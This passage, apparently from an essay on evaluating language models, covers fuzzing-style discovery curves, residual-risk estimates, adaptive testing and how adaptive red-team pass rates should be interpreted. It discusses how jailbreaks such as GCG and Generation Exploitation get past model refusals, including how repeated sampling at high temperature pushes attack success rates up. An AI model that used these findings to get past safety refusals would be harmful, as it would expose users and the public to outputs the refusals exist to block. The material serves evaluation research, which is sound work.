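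In the largest check so far, *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) from Alibaba approved 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some corrections affected only the explanation of an answer, which does not change a model's score. The table shows the accuracy of four of the models they tested on questions without images, before and after the corrections. "Repaired questions" are those with a change to the question or the answer.

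| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Repaired questions, original | Repaired questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The gain over all questions is about a quarter of the gain on the repaired ones, which suggests that roughly a quarter of the questions had a fault that could affect the score. After correction, the models also did better on the repaired questions than on the whole exam. We would expect this if many of the repaired questions were fairly ordinary and had survived the filter because their listed answers were wrong. The evidence is imperfect because the rest of the exam still includes the uncertain questions. Zhai and colleagues also used models' answers to help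 find and repair faults, which may have biased some corrections towards answers that models tend to give.

Even after the corrections, GPT-5.2 failed 57% of the questions. The errors had lowered every model's score, but the seven models for which Zhai and colleagues give full results finished in the same order before and after the corrections. In the filtering experiments on MNLI, by contrast, the order changed.

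Filtering may not be the only cause of these errors, since questions this difficult are hard to check even without a filter. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an expert review of six physics benchmarks, all of which had faults such as incorrect solutions, ambiguous wording or grading mistakes. On the corrected questions, GPT-5.6-Sol scored above 90% on every benchmark when a question counted as solved if at least one of four attempts was right.

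### How far the objection reaches

The measurement critics are right that a score on selected failures is a poor estimate of average ability, but this does not show that the ability is high. A model that fails 1% of ordinary questions and one that fails 50% will each score zero on a test made from its own mistakes. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs results on questions chosen without regard to whether the models fail them.

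The objection also does not invalidate individual failures, and one failure can still refute a claim that a system never fails in a certain way. A correct response may be marked wrong because the official answer is wrong, and a model that fails once may succeed when asked again. But if the official answer is right, the tester's reason for asking the question does not affect whether the model's answer was wrong.

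The criticism applies to some adaptive searches more than others. Brown and colleagues' program kept only its target's failures, so a low score on the finished set was inevitable. CART counts every test in a run, including passes, so a target that never failed would keep a pass rate of 100%. Its low pass rates therefore contain some information about the target, although they vary with the generator, much as the MNLI scores varied with the filter.

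Evaluators can also look for weaknesses without making low scores inevitable. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, chose simple questions on which failure would be surprising, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models scored between 96% and 98% on single attempts. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and closely related versions of a question, their average fell to 85.8%. The stricter score exposes unreliability, but a model could still get 100%.

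Bowman and Dahl themselves proposed occasional adversarial testing competitions, alongside ordinary benchmarks, to compare how hard it is to find valid failures in different systems. If the same testers need 50 attempts to find a failure in one model and 500 in another, the difference is informative even though both lists of results contain only failures.

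## The case that the curve measures the search, as in software fuzzing

The number of attempts needed to find a failure depends on the search as well as the system. Software engineers know this from fuzzing, which tests a program by running it on many automatically generated inputs. In their view, a falling pass rate records the results of one sampling process, and it supports conclusions about undiscovered failures only if someone has modelled how that process picks its samples.

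Fuzzing researchers usually plot the number of distinct failures, or of new program behaviours, found so far against testing effort. This discovery curve can behave very differently from the pass rate. In the earlier example of an assistant with three types of request, the generator ended up running 90% of its tests on type C, and the pass rate fell to 46%. If every type C failure has the same cause, the discovery curve hardly moved during that fall, because the search kept finding the same problem. Another search might find a new kind of failure in one of every 100 tests. Its pass rate would stay at 99% while its discovery curve kept climbing.

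### Fuzzing with and without feedback

A basic fuzzer takes a valid file, such as a photograph, changes parts of it at random, runs the program on the altered file, and starts again. It doesn't use the results of earlier runs to choose later inputs, so the odds of producing any particular input stay the same throughout. Engineers call this blackbox fuzzing.

Coverage-guided fuzzing, also called greybox fuzzing, adds a feedback loop. The fuzzer records each file's coverage, meaning the parts of the program's code that the file causes to run. If a changed file reaches code that no earlier file reached, the fuzzer adds it to its starting files, known as seeds, and later changes it further. As Liyanage, Lee and colleagues explain in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (2024), the hope is that variants of such a file are more likely to reach new code.

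Adaptive searches on language models mostly reward inputs that make the model fail, whereas a coverage-guided fuzzer rewards inputs that produce new behaviour, whether or not the program fails. Fuzzing researchers therefore have far more to count, since a program has many more harmless behaviours than bugs.

### Estimating what remains from what turned up once

Some researchers had argued that a fuzzing run without a crash gives no degree of confidence that the program is free of bugs, however long the run. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) proposed borrowing a method from ecology. An ecologist who collects insects in a rainforest will catch the common species many times and miss many rare ones. The number of species caught only once or twice helps the ecologist estimate how many insects belong to species not yet caught. In Böhme's model, each test input is an insect, and the kind of behaviour it triggers,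 such as a path through the code or a particular crash, is its species.

The main quantity is the discovery probability, the chance that the next test reveals a kind not seen before. Suppose that each test shows one kind of behaviour, and that kind *i* turns up with probability *p*ᵢ in every test. An unseen kind turns up on the next test if all *n* tests so far missed it and the next one hits it, so the expected discovery probability is

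*U*(*n*) = Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ

Now count the kinds that turned up exactly once, and call this number *f*₁. Any of the *n* tests could have been the one that hit, so on average

*f*₁ = Σ *n* *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

Dividing by *n* gives Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the discovery probability one test earlier. After thousands of tests the difference is negligible, so *f*₁/*n* is a good estimate of the chance that the next test reveals something new. This is the Good–Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* introduces it through Turing's work on the Enigma.

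This also follows without algebra. With fixed odds, the order of the tests doesn't matter, so any of them could have come last. The last test is a discovery only if no other test showed the same kind, which is true of *f*₁/*n* of the tests.

If a fuzzer has run 10,000 tests and 12 kinds of behaviour have turned up exactly once, the estimate is 12/10,000, or 0.12%. The estimate would be the same whether the fuzzer had found 15 kinds in all or 1,500.

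The estimate is useful even when no test has failed. A first crash would be a new kind of behaviour, so the chance of a crash on the next test cannot be higher than the chance of any new kind, which is about 0.12%. Fuzzing researchers use the term "residual risk" for the chance that the next test reveals a bug. Harmless behaviours seen only once put a limit on this risk even before anyone has seen a bug. This holds only if a crash counts as its own kind of behaviour. A bug can lie in code that the fuzzer has already run, and triggering it would add no coverage, so the chance of new coverage alone is not a strict limit.

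A residual risk of 0.12% per test is not reassuring when a fuzzer runs 1,000 tests a second, because it allows about one crash a second. In Böhme's example, a client requires a limit of one in 100 million.

### When one input covers a thousand things

In practice, an input runs many pieces of code, often together because some code is reachable only through other code. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives the example of an imaginary program whose first run covers 23 pieces of code, each seen once. The formula then gives 23/1, which cannot be a probability. When one input can run several pieces, the formula estimates the average number of new pieces per test, which is never lower than the discovery probability but can be far higher.

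Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that run at least one piece of code no other test has run, and divide that by the number of tests. In their example, the 100th test enters a rarely used part of the program and covers about a thousand new pieces. The older estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, while theirs rises from 0.02 to 0.03.

They tried both estimates on eight real programs, with feedback switched off and 20 runs for each program. To get a true value for comparison, they continued each run and counted how many of the later tests reached new code. The median error of the new estimate was about a fifth of the older one's. For the database program SQLite, the true discovery probability fell to one in 1,000 after 6.4 minutes on average. The new estimate reached that level after 7.2 minutes and the older one after almost six hours.

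Neither estimate was close to the chance of finding a bug. On four programs with bugs that the fuzzer could find within a day, the new estimate was roughly 40 to 350 times too high, and the older one about 125 to 3,600 times too high. These errors are cautious, since they would lead an engineer to test for longer than necessary, but feedback can also make an estimate too low.

### Adaptive bias

The Good–Turing estimate is valid only if the odds of each outcome stay fixed, but a coverage-guided fuzzer changes them whenever it saves a new seed. A test from the first hour no longer represents the next test, because the fuzzer generated it from a different set of seeds. The error from applying a fixed-odds estimate to such a search is called adaptive bias.

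The follow-up tests also distort the count of behaviours seen only once. After finding a new kind of behaviour, the fuzzer makes variants of the file that produced it, and many of the variants produce the same behaviour again, which removes that kind from the count. Suppose follow-up tests in the earlier example had reproduced ten of the 12 behaviours seen once. Only two would remain, and after 10,000 tests the estimate would be 0.02% instead of 0.12%, even though the new seeds may have raised the true chance of another discovery.

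Böhme recognised this problem in 2018, though the early evidence was encouraging. On six programs, with a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing by a coverage-guided tool called AFL, the estimates had fairly little bias and improved as the runs went on. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimates designed for blackbox fuzzing "systematically and substantially" understate the risk when the fuzzer learns. An engineer who stops once the estimate falls to the permitted level may need a run orders of magnitude longer to bring the true risk down that far.

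Böhme and colleagues proposed two kinds of correction, and Lee and Böhme later tested one of each kind with feedback switched on. Reset counts single sightings only since the fuzzer last added a seed. Its estimates were too low by a factor of at least 100 on all eight programs, and by about 2,600 on average (averaging the errors on a logarithmic scale). Mean Local keeps a separate record for each seed and combines the results according to how often the fuzzer uses each one. Its estimates were too high by a factor of about 70 on average. Allowing for bundles of code reduced that average to about 33, with errors ranging from a factor of about 2 for SQLite to nearly 700 for a program that reads data files.

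An estimate that is too high wastes computer time, but one that is too low can lead an engineer to release unsafe software. Mean Local is the better choice for this reason, though its estimates are still off by a factor of 33 on average. Estimation is probably harder for people who evaluate language models, because their tests are slower and a failure is harder to identify with certainty than a crash.

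Liyanage, Lee and colleagues had more success with a related problem, predicting how fast a fuzzer will reach new code later in a run. They recorded which code ran in each 15-minute interval, divided the run into overlapping stretches, and shuffled the intervals within each stretch. A shuffled stretch resembles blackbox fuzzing with the odds fixed at their average for that period, so the ordinary formulas apply to it. They then estimated the rate of new coverage in each stretch, plotted the rates against time on log-log axes, and extended the resulting straight line.

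They compared the method with a standard one from ecology that ignores adaptive bias, using 30 week-long runs of each of five programs. On four programs, the new method's error was at least ten times smaller. The ecological method usually predicted too little new coverage. On the fifth, *readelf*, the new method was only slightly better, apparently because feedback had distorted the sampling less.

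### What a flattening curve means

Even without feedback, a discovery curve flattens long before the discoveries run out. In the fixed-odds model, the expected number of kinds found after *n* tests is

*S*(*n*) = Σ [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ]

Suppose a program has five bugs that each turn up once in 1,000 tests, five that turn up once in 10,000, five once in 100,000, and so on. A fuzzer will have found about nine bugs after 10,000 tests, about 14 after 100,000, and about 19 after a million. Each new group of five takes ten times as much testing as the previous one. On a linear time axis the curve looks almost flat, although ten times as much testing would always find about five more bugs.

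Real programs behave in much this way. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) analysed more than four years of processor time from two popular coverage-guided fuzzers run on nearly 300 open-source programs. They found that discovering new bugs, or covering new code, at a steady rate required exponentially more tests. Finding the same bugs faster was much easier. They estimated that 512 machines could repeat six hours of one machine's discoveries in less than a minute. They did this by rescaling the times from real runs and assuming that extra machines share their findings instantly, which makes their estimates optimistic.

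In their hypothetical example, Google, which was fuzzing on more than 25,000 machines in 2020, stops finding new bugs. It then uses 100 times as many machines for a month and finds five critical ones. After Google fixes them, an attacker using the same fuzzer would need another hundredfold increase, to 250 million machines, to find at most five more in a month. Here a flat curve means that anyone who searches the same way would need many more machines to find the next bug, but an attacker with a better method may not.

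A curve can also steepen again. When Böhme and Falk ran AFL on *libxml2*, coverage rose unexpectedly toward the end of the run. They extended the runs to three months and found two phases, each with its own steady rate on a logarithmic time scale. Extrapolating from the first phase would have underestimated later coverage.

Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023), in *Reachable Coverage*, looked for true plateaus in week-long runs of 11 fuzzers on 32 programs, which had taken more than a century of processor time. When they plotted coverage against the logarithm of time, only one program showed any sign of having reached its maximum. On a linear time scale, a coverage curve always seems to level off.

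If new kinds of failure followed the same pattern as software bugs, we would expect the flat stretch in CART's longer runs, between the 225th and 285th tests, to contain only roughly a tenth as many new kinds as all the tests from about the 28th to the 285th.

Some researchers try to estimate the height at which the curve will level off. One common formula adds *f*₁²/(2*f*₂) unseen kinds to those already found, where *f*₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. With 12 kinds seen once and six seen twice, it adds 12. This is an estimate of the minimum, because a remaining discovery probability of 0.12% might belong to one unseen kind or be divided among a million extremely rare ones, and the tests so far can't distinguish these cases.

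Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues compared seven such estimators. On programs whose true maximum was unknown, all seven predicted false peaks, meaning the fuzzer later covered more code than the predicted maximum. One proposed remedy is to wait until the number of kinds seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice, on the theory that feedback makes little difference by then.

Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, designed two tests of this remedy. They plan to run the same fuzzer with and without feedback on real programs and check whether the two estimates agree at that point. They also plan to generate ten artificial programs with a known amount of reachable code, so that they can measure the error directly. Each program will get 30 runs of at least a week. The paper gives no results,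 so the remedy is still a hypothesis.

### Counting kinds of failure in a language model

Before drawing a discovery curve for a language model, an evaluator has to decide which failures count as the same. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a failure case, one wrong answer, from a failure mode, a recurring kind of failure with a common cause. Its program searches for cases and then groups them into modes.

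The program divides its search between questions on new topics and small variations on earlier questions. To choose which earlier question to vary, it scores each one by the failure rate among the questions already derived from it, plus a bonus if it has rarely used that question. It asks only questions whose answers it can check, for example by searching the web or running code.

After the search, GPT-5.2 describes how each wrong answer differs from the correct one. Another model converts the question and this description into a list of numbers, and a clustering program groups failures with similar numbers. Using the question alone would tend to group failures by topic, so a wrong date and a misread "not" might count as the same failure because both questions were about history. Finally, a language model describes the weakness in each group after examining its typical members, members at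 its edge, and the most similar questions that the target answered correctly.

The clustering program treats isolated failures as noise. This makes sense for Huang and colleagues, who want recurring weaknesses, but the Good–Turing estimate depends on the number of failures that resemble no other. An evaluator who counted only the finished groups would find no kind of failure that occurred just once, and would estimate the chance of a new kind as zero regardless of how many kinds remained undiscovered.

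The estimate also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the failures. Suppose a model fails 60 of 1,000 tests drawn with fixed probabilities, and three evaluators group those failures differently.

| Grouping | Kinds of failure | Kinds seen once | Estimated chance that the next test reveals a new kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| Narrow | 30 | 18 | 1.8% |
| Every failure separate | 60 | 60 | 6% |

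In the last row the estimate equals the failure rate, because every failure counts as a discovery. A reader could conclude from the first row that the search is complete. Both evaluators' arithmetic is correct, but they count failure modes differently. The meeting assistants' unsupported numbers, for instance, could reasonably count as one failure mode or as separate modes for dates, prices and headcounts.

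Fuzzing researchers also choose what to count, and the slope of their curve depends on whether they count branches of code or more detailed features of a run. But a computer can check whether two inputs ran the same branch, while deciding whether two wrong answers have the same cause often takes judgment. An evaluator should therefore set the rule for grouping wrong answers before the search and report the curve under more than one rule.

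When a search finds no failures, the limit on a program's residual risk is based on harmless behaviours that turned up once. Applying this to a language model is harder, because a model has no list of branches to check. An evaluator would have to sort its acceptable answers into kinds as well as its failures, and there is no agreed way to do that. Even a perfect grouping would not remove adaptive bias, because Huang and colleagues' search deliberately varies earlier questions, which makes repeated failures more likely.

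### Residual risk belongs to the generator's inputs

Every probability in this kind of analysis refers to the inputs that a particular fuzzer generates. If the fuzzer damages photographs at random, a residual risk of 0.12% means that the next damaged photograph has a 0.12% chance of revealing a bug. Users mostly open undamaged photographs, and the program might crash on those more or less often. Researchers have to measure separately whether the bugs that fuzzers find cause trouble for users.

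The figure can also change while the program stays the same. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues point out that a fuzzer cannot find bugs in code its inputs cannot reach, and that better seeds may let it reach more of the code. A residual risk close to zero may only mean that the fuzzer has exhausted the part of the program it can reach.

In the example with three types of request, suppose the generator now sends only type C, and all type C failures have one cause. Once the generator has found that failure, its discovery probability is practically zero. The pass rate would be 40% and the discovery curve would be flat. Type B would still cause 19,800 failures a day, but the developer couldn't learn about them from either measurement.

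An evaluator could apply Good–Turing to actual use by sampling users' requests at random. The number of kinds of failure seen exactly once, divided by the number of requests sampled, would then estimate the chance that the next user's request reveals a new kind. But random sampling finds rare failures slowly.

To compare two models, an evaluator can use discovery curves produced with the same generator, judge and grouping rule. The comparison should cover several amounts of testing. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues report that rankings of fuzzers after one hour and after 23 hours agreed only moderately. Similarly, a model that yields fewer kinds of failure than another in the first 100 tests could yield more in the first 10,000.

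## What an adaptive pass rate estimates

A discovery curve counts kinds of failure, but most adaptive evaluations report a single pass rate. People disagree about that number partly because they want to learn different quantities from it, which statisticians call estimands. A security team may want to know what share of harmful requests a persistent attacker could get answered, while a product team may want to know how often ordinary users will run into a failure. Both can call their result a failure rate, and both can be right even if one gets 98% and the other 1%.

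### Repeated attempts

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a harmful request on one occasion and answer it on the next. If *p* is the chance of failure on one attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* at 1%, this comes to about 10% for ten attempts and 98% for 392.

The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison of two jailbreaks, which *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines. The developers of Generation Exploitation reported that it worked on 89% of harmful prompts against Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for GCG. GCG searches for a string of characters to add to the prompt, while Generation Exploitation leaves the prompt unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words.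 For each prompt, the developers drew eight replies under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and used a scoring model to pick the reply most likely to count as a success. For GCG, they ran the search for 500 steps and then drew one reply.

The 89% is therefore a rough estimate of the share of prompts that fail at least once in 392 replies, and the 31% estimates the share that fail on a single reply. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing the two figures to judging a new drug by two-year survival and the old one by three-year survival. A fairer comparison would have counted GCG as successful if any of 392 strings from its 500 steps had worked.

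They also tested whether the settings themselves made the model less safe. Using 100 harmful prompts and two Llama 2 models, they drew 49 replies to each prompt under each setting. The success rate on a single reply stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the replies are). But the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made many prompts less likely to succeed, but gave others a small chance of success where they had almost none before. Over 49 attempts, many prompts with a small chance succeed at least once.

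The share of prompts that fail at least once over many attempts depends on how the failures are spread across prompts. Suppose the average failure rate on one attempt is 20%. After 49 attempts, the share is still 20% if a fifth of the prompts always fail and the rest never do, but it is practically 100% if every prompt fails a fifth of the time. We also can't infer the spread from the share. A result of 83% after 50 attempts could come from prompts that each fail 3.5% of the time, or from a set in which 83% always fail and the others never do.

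The 83% comes from an experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues. Chu and colleagues (2024) had compared 17 jailbreak methods, allowing about 50 attempts per prompt, but had tried the unaltered prompts only once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unaltered prompts 50 times each, at a high temperature, to Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in that comparison. For 83% of the prompts, the judge counted at least one reply as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had reached 88%, and most of the others had stayed below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the five-point gap may mean little, and retries also give a judge more chances to make mistakes. Still, much of the jailbreaks' success may have come from repeated attempts rather than from the methods themselves. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports success within *k* attempts show that the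 attack does better than sending the plain prompt *k* times.

The right number of attempts, *k*, depends on the threat model. If a service suspends an account after five harmful requests, an attacker with one account and a 1% chance per attempt will succeed about 5% of the time. An attacker who has downloaded the model can try thousands of times. An evaluator who saves the result of every attempt can report the failure rate for several values of *k*, so readers can choose the one that fits their case.

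Evaluators also differ in what they let an attacker change between attempts. Suppose one wording of a jailbreak works on 30 prompts out of 100 and a second wording works on a different 30. An attacker who can choose the wording for each prompt succeeds on 60%, but one who must use the same wording throughout succeeds on 30%. Researchers have called both figures "Top-1".

### Failures that happened by chance

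Suppose a model has a 5% chance of failing each of 1,000 prompts. An evaluator runs each prompt once and keeps the roughly 50 that the model fails as a difficult test set. The model's recorded score on that set is 0%, but when the evaluator runs the set again, the model passes about 95% of the prompts.

The chance of failure was 5% throughout, so neither the collapse nor the recovery is real. The evaluator selected the prompts on which the model had done badly by chance, and the bad luck did not repeat. This is regression to the mean. When cases are selected for their extreme results, their next results tend to be closer to the average.

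Most real test sets contain some lasting weaknesses as well as bad luck. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 prompts always fail and the other 980 fail 3% of the time. The first run again produces about 50 failures, but now about 42% of them fail the second time. In general, a prompt with failure rate *p*ᵢ has that chance of entering the set and the same chance of failing again, so we would expect the share that fails again to be about

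Σ *p*ᵢ² / Σ *p*ᵢ

When failed prompts are run a second time, their expected failure rate equals the ordinary failure rate if all the prompts are alike, and 100% if each prompt either always fails or never does. A second run is an easy way to see how much of a difficult set is due to chance, but it has to involve fresh randomness. A model at temperature zero will mostly repeat its first answer, so the evaluator would need to reword the prompts to find out whether the failures depended on their exact wording.

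Because of regression to the mean, the pass rate would rise from 0% to 95% if the unchanged model were run again on the same 50 prompts. A developer who adjusts the model after the first run can easily mistake this rise for a successful repair.

Choosing the best of many attacks has a similar effect. Suppose an evaluator tries 100 jailbreak wordings on 100 prompts, and each wording has a true success rate of 5%. The best wording will probably appear to work on about 11% of those prompts, but it will work on only about 5% of new ones. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore treat success on the prompts used to choose an attack and success on fresh prompts as different estimands. Google DeepMind avoided this problem in the Gemini tests by using fresh conversations.

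### A changed mix of tests

A changed mix of tests can lower the pass rate even when testers try each prompt once and count every result. In the earlier example with three types of request, the pass rate fell to 46%, although the assistant failed only about 0.35% of requests in actual use.

Importance weighting can correct for the difference between the mix of requests in the tests and the mix in actual use. The evaluator multiplies each result by a weight, which is that request type's share of actual use divided by its share of the tests.

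| Request type | Share of use | Share of tests | Weight | Failure rate | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 5% | 18 | 0.1% | 0.090% |
| B | 9.9% | 5% | 1.98 | 2% | 0.198% |
| C | 0.1% | 90% | 0.0011 | 60% | 0.060% |

Each contribution is the share of tests times the weight times the failure rate. The share of tests cancels out, and the contributions add up to 0.348%, the true average failure rate in use.

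Reweighting assumes that requests of a given type fail as often in testing as in use. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Intervention*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, explains that it works when only the mix of questions differs between the two. If the developer has changed the model or its instructions since the test, the evaluator needs new results.

The evaluator also has to know how likely the search was to pick each test. In a program like CART, the rule for selecting risk categories is explicit, so someone could in principle calculate the odds of choosing each category in each round. But a language model writes the prompts within each category, and nobody knows how likely it was to write a given prompt or how often users write similar ones. Weighting by category would correct the balance between categories, but it would treat the generated prompts as typical of what users ask, even though they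 were meant to be harder. Evaluators can estimate the missing odds by training a classifier to tell test prompts from users' prompts, but the weights are then only as good as the classifier.

Every type of request that occurs in use also needs some chance of appearing in the tests. If the generator sends only type C, the results contain no information about the other 99.9% of requests, and weighting cannot recover it. In this case, one common version of the formula divides the weighted failures by the number of tests and gives 0.06%, while the other divides them by the sum of the weights and gives 60%.

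Large weights make the estimate noisy even when all the conditions hold. Suppose 1,000 tests follow the late mix in the table, so 50 are type A. A single failure among those 50 adds 1.8 percentage points to the estimate, about five times the true average. The chance of such a failure is only 5%, so about 70% of runs would give an estimate that is too low and a few would give one that is far too high. The standard error, or typical size of the error, is about 0.45 points, compared with 0.19 for 1,000 requests drawn at random from actual use.

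A quick check is the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is about 61, so for estimating an average, the 1,000 tests are roughly as informative as 61 evenly weighted ones. Some evaluators cap the weights to reduce the noise. A cap of 5 would limit the effect of one type A failure to half a percentage point, but it would also lower the estimate to 0.28% on average. It is better to limit the weights in advance by drawing one test in ten at random from actual use, so that no weight can exceed 10.

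The evaluator can also use a statistical model to predict the result for every request, then correct the average prediction by the weighted average of the model's errors on the requests actually tested. Stanford AIMS Lab calls this doubly robust estimation, because with enough data it gives the right answer if either the predictions or the sampling odds are right. When the predictions are good, the errors are small, so the large weights distort the estimate less.

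### Computerised adaptive testing

In computerised adaptive testing, which some nursing and medical licensing exams use, a correct answer usually leads to a harder question and a wrong answer to an easier one, so a strong candidate and a weak candidate may both get about half their questions right. The examiner therefore ignores the percentage and estimates each candidate's ability from the difficulty of the questions.

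The method relies on item response theory, a statistical model of test answers. In a common version, the chance that a candidate of ability θ answers a question correctly is

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* measures how sharply it separates strong candidates from weak ones. The examiner estimates *a* and *b* beforehand from other candidates' answers. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%.

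The examiner also learns most from those questions. The information in an answer is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), which is highest when *P* is 50%. One such question gives about as much information as five questions that the candidate has a 95% chance of getting right, or 25 questions with a 99% chance. After each answer, the program updates its estimate of θ and picks the question that gives the most information at that level. It can stop when the standard error, which is one divided by the square root of the total information, is small enough.

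Suppose model X has an ability of 2 and model Y an ability of 0, and each receives questions at its own level. Both score 50%. But if we give both models a question with *b* = 0 and *a* = 1, X has an 88% chance of passing and Y a 50% chance. The raw pass rate on an adaptive test of this kind is almost meaningless, but we can still use the answers to compare the models.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues applied the method to models during training (*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, 2025). They found that scoring by ability made results on one benchmark better predictors of results on another, and that choosing questions adaptively made scores fluctuate less from one stage of training to the next.

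*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) applied adaptive testing to finished models. It used answers from more than 3,000 models to estimate the difficulty of questions from five benchmarks. Its program, ATLAS, needed 30 to 89 questions per benchmark to estimate a model's ability. On HellaSwag, a common-sense test, ATLAS used 41 of about 5,600 questions, and its ability estimates differed from those based on all the questions by 0.16 on average, on a scale that runs from about −3 to 3.

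Ability and accuracy are different estimands. On WinoGrande, another common-sense test, two models both answered 83.3% of the questions correctly, but one had an ability of 1.2 and the other 0.6, because the first did better on the hard questions. To get the ordinary pass rate, an evaluator has to convert the ability estimate back by calculating the model's chance of success on each question in the benchmark. Li and colleagues did this with an average error of less than five percentage points on every benchmark, which shows that an adaptive test can recover the original pass rate. The reduction in the number of questions was modest, however. On the three benchmarks for which they give the main results, 100 random questions gave about the same error as 30 to 37 adaptive ones.

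The method can also separate models that look equally safe. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) applied it to six safety benchmarks. On one set of 1,000 hostile prompts, 67 of 77 models gave safe answers more than 95% of the time, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The differences at the top depend on very few answers, since a model that scores 99.9% has failed only one prompt. Where a short adaptive test could closely reproduce a benchmark's full ranking, it used at least 80% fewer prompts.

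This works only if the question bank has hard enough questions. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 38 models on a Chinese medical exam with 2,815 questions, whose difficulty they knew from the answers of more than 40,000 students. The adaptive test used 37 questions on average. The bank had few questions at the level of the best models, so those models still passed about 90% of theirs and needed around 70 questions to reach the same precision. The paper also reports that the adaptive test reproduced the full ranking of the 38 models exactly, which is hard to believe because the stopping rule allowed a standard error of 0.3 and many neighbouring models differed by less than 0.05.

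Nobody has measured the difficulty of questions that a generator has just written. *Raising the Bar* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to estimate it for tests of bias, ethics and toxicity. A generator writes questions at a requested difficulty, eight models answer them, and the program estimates the actual difficulty from the answers. It then updates each model's score using only the questions whose estimated difficulty is close to the requested level. This allows the generator to adapt without pushing the score towards zero, but all the models have to answer every new question.

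A more serious limit of computerised adaptive testing is that it summarises the whole model with one number. Suppose most assistants handle type C requests easily, but ours fails 60% of them. The program would class type C as easy and rarely include those requests once it had rated our assistant as strong. This makes the method a poor way to find unexpected weaknesses, which is the usual purpose of an adaptive search.

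### Estimating the average and finding failures separately

An evaluator who wants both an average and a list of failures can use a different procedure for each. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind program that does this. The program scores a failure as 1 and a success as 0. One procedure estimates the average score over a benchmark, and the other looks for the inputs most likely to cause failures.

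Both procedures use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every question a predicted score and a measure of uncertainty. The program uses results from previously tested models to find which questions models tend to pass or fail together. If models that failed question 12 usually failed question 40 too, a failure on question 12 raises the predicted chance of failure on question 40. The estimated average is the mean of the predicted scores for all questions, including those the program did not select.

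To estimate the average, the program picks the question that will most reduce the uncertainty in its estimate. In a Gaussian process with fixed settings, this reduction depends on the questions asked and not on the answers. The program could choose every question before the target model answers any, so this part of the program cannot shift towards questions the model fails.

When Gemini 2.5 Flash was tested on 1% of each benchmark's questions, the version that used earlier models' scores had an error of 1.3 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 4.0 for random sampling. On law questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the errors were 0.6 and 6.3 points. Across four benchmarks, the other methods needed 8 to 65 times as many questions to come within one percentage point of the true average.

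Those savings depend heavily on the earlier results. The program's estimate was often within a point after one or two questions, when it had almost no information about the target model except that it probably resembled the others. Choosing the wrong models for comparison could make the error up to 100 times larger, and the program gives no estimate if it has fewer than three similar models. On benchmarks with no earlier results, a version that relied on the wording of the questions did worse than random sampling on three of nine datasets. The proof that the estimate is unbiased also assumes that the new model's scores follow the same overall pattern as the earlier models' scores, which may not be true of a model with a new kind of weakness.

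To search for failures, the program instead looks for questions that the tested model is predicted to fail and, among those, picks the ones with the least certain predictions. It can also give such questions to a language model as examples and ask for harder ones, and can require each new question to be on a different topic so that the search does not keep finding the same failure. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in runs of 100 questions. StrategyQA tests reasoning that takes several unstated steps. The guided rows are for the version that used the wording of the questions without further training.

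| How the program chose questions | Failure rate, StrategyQA type | Failure rate, GSM8K type |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the benchmark | 17.3% | 7.0% |
| From the benchmark, guided by expected failures | 48.0% | 30.0% |
| Newly written, without guidance | 30.3% | 7.3% |
| Newly written, guided by expected failures | 40.3% | 27.7% |
| Newly written, guided and spread across topics | 26.0% | 31.3% |

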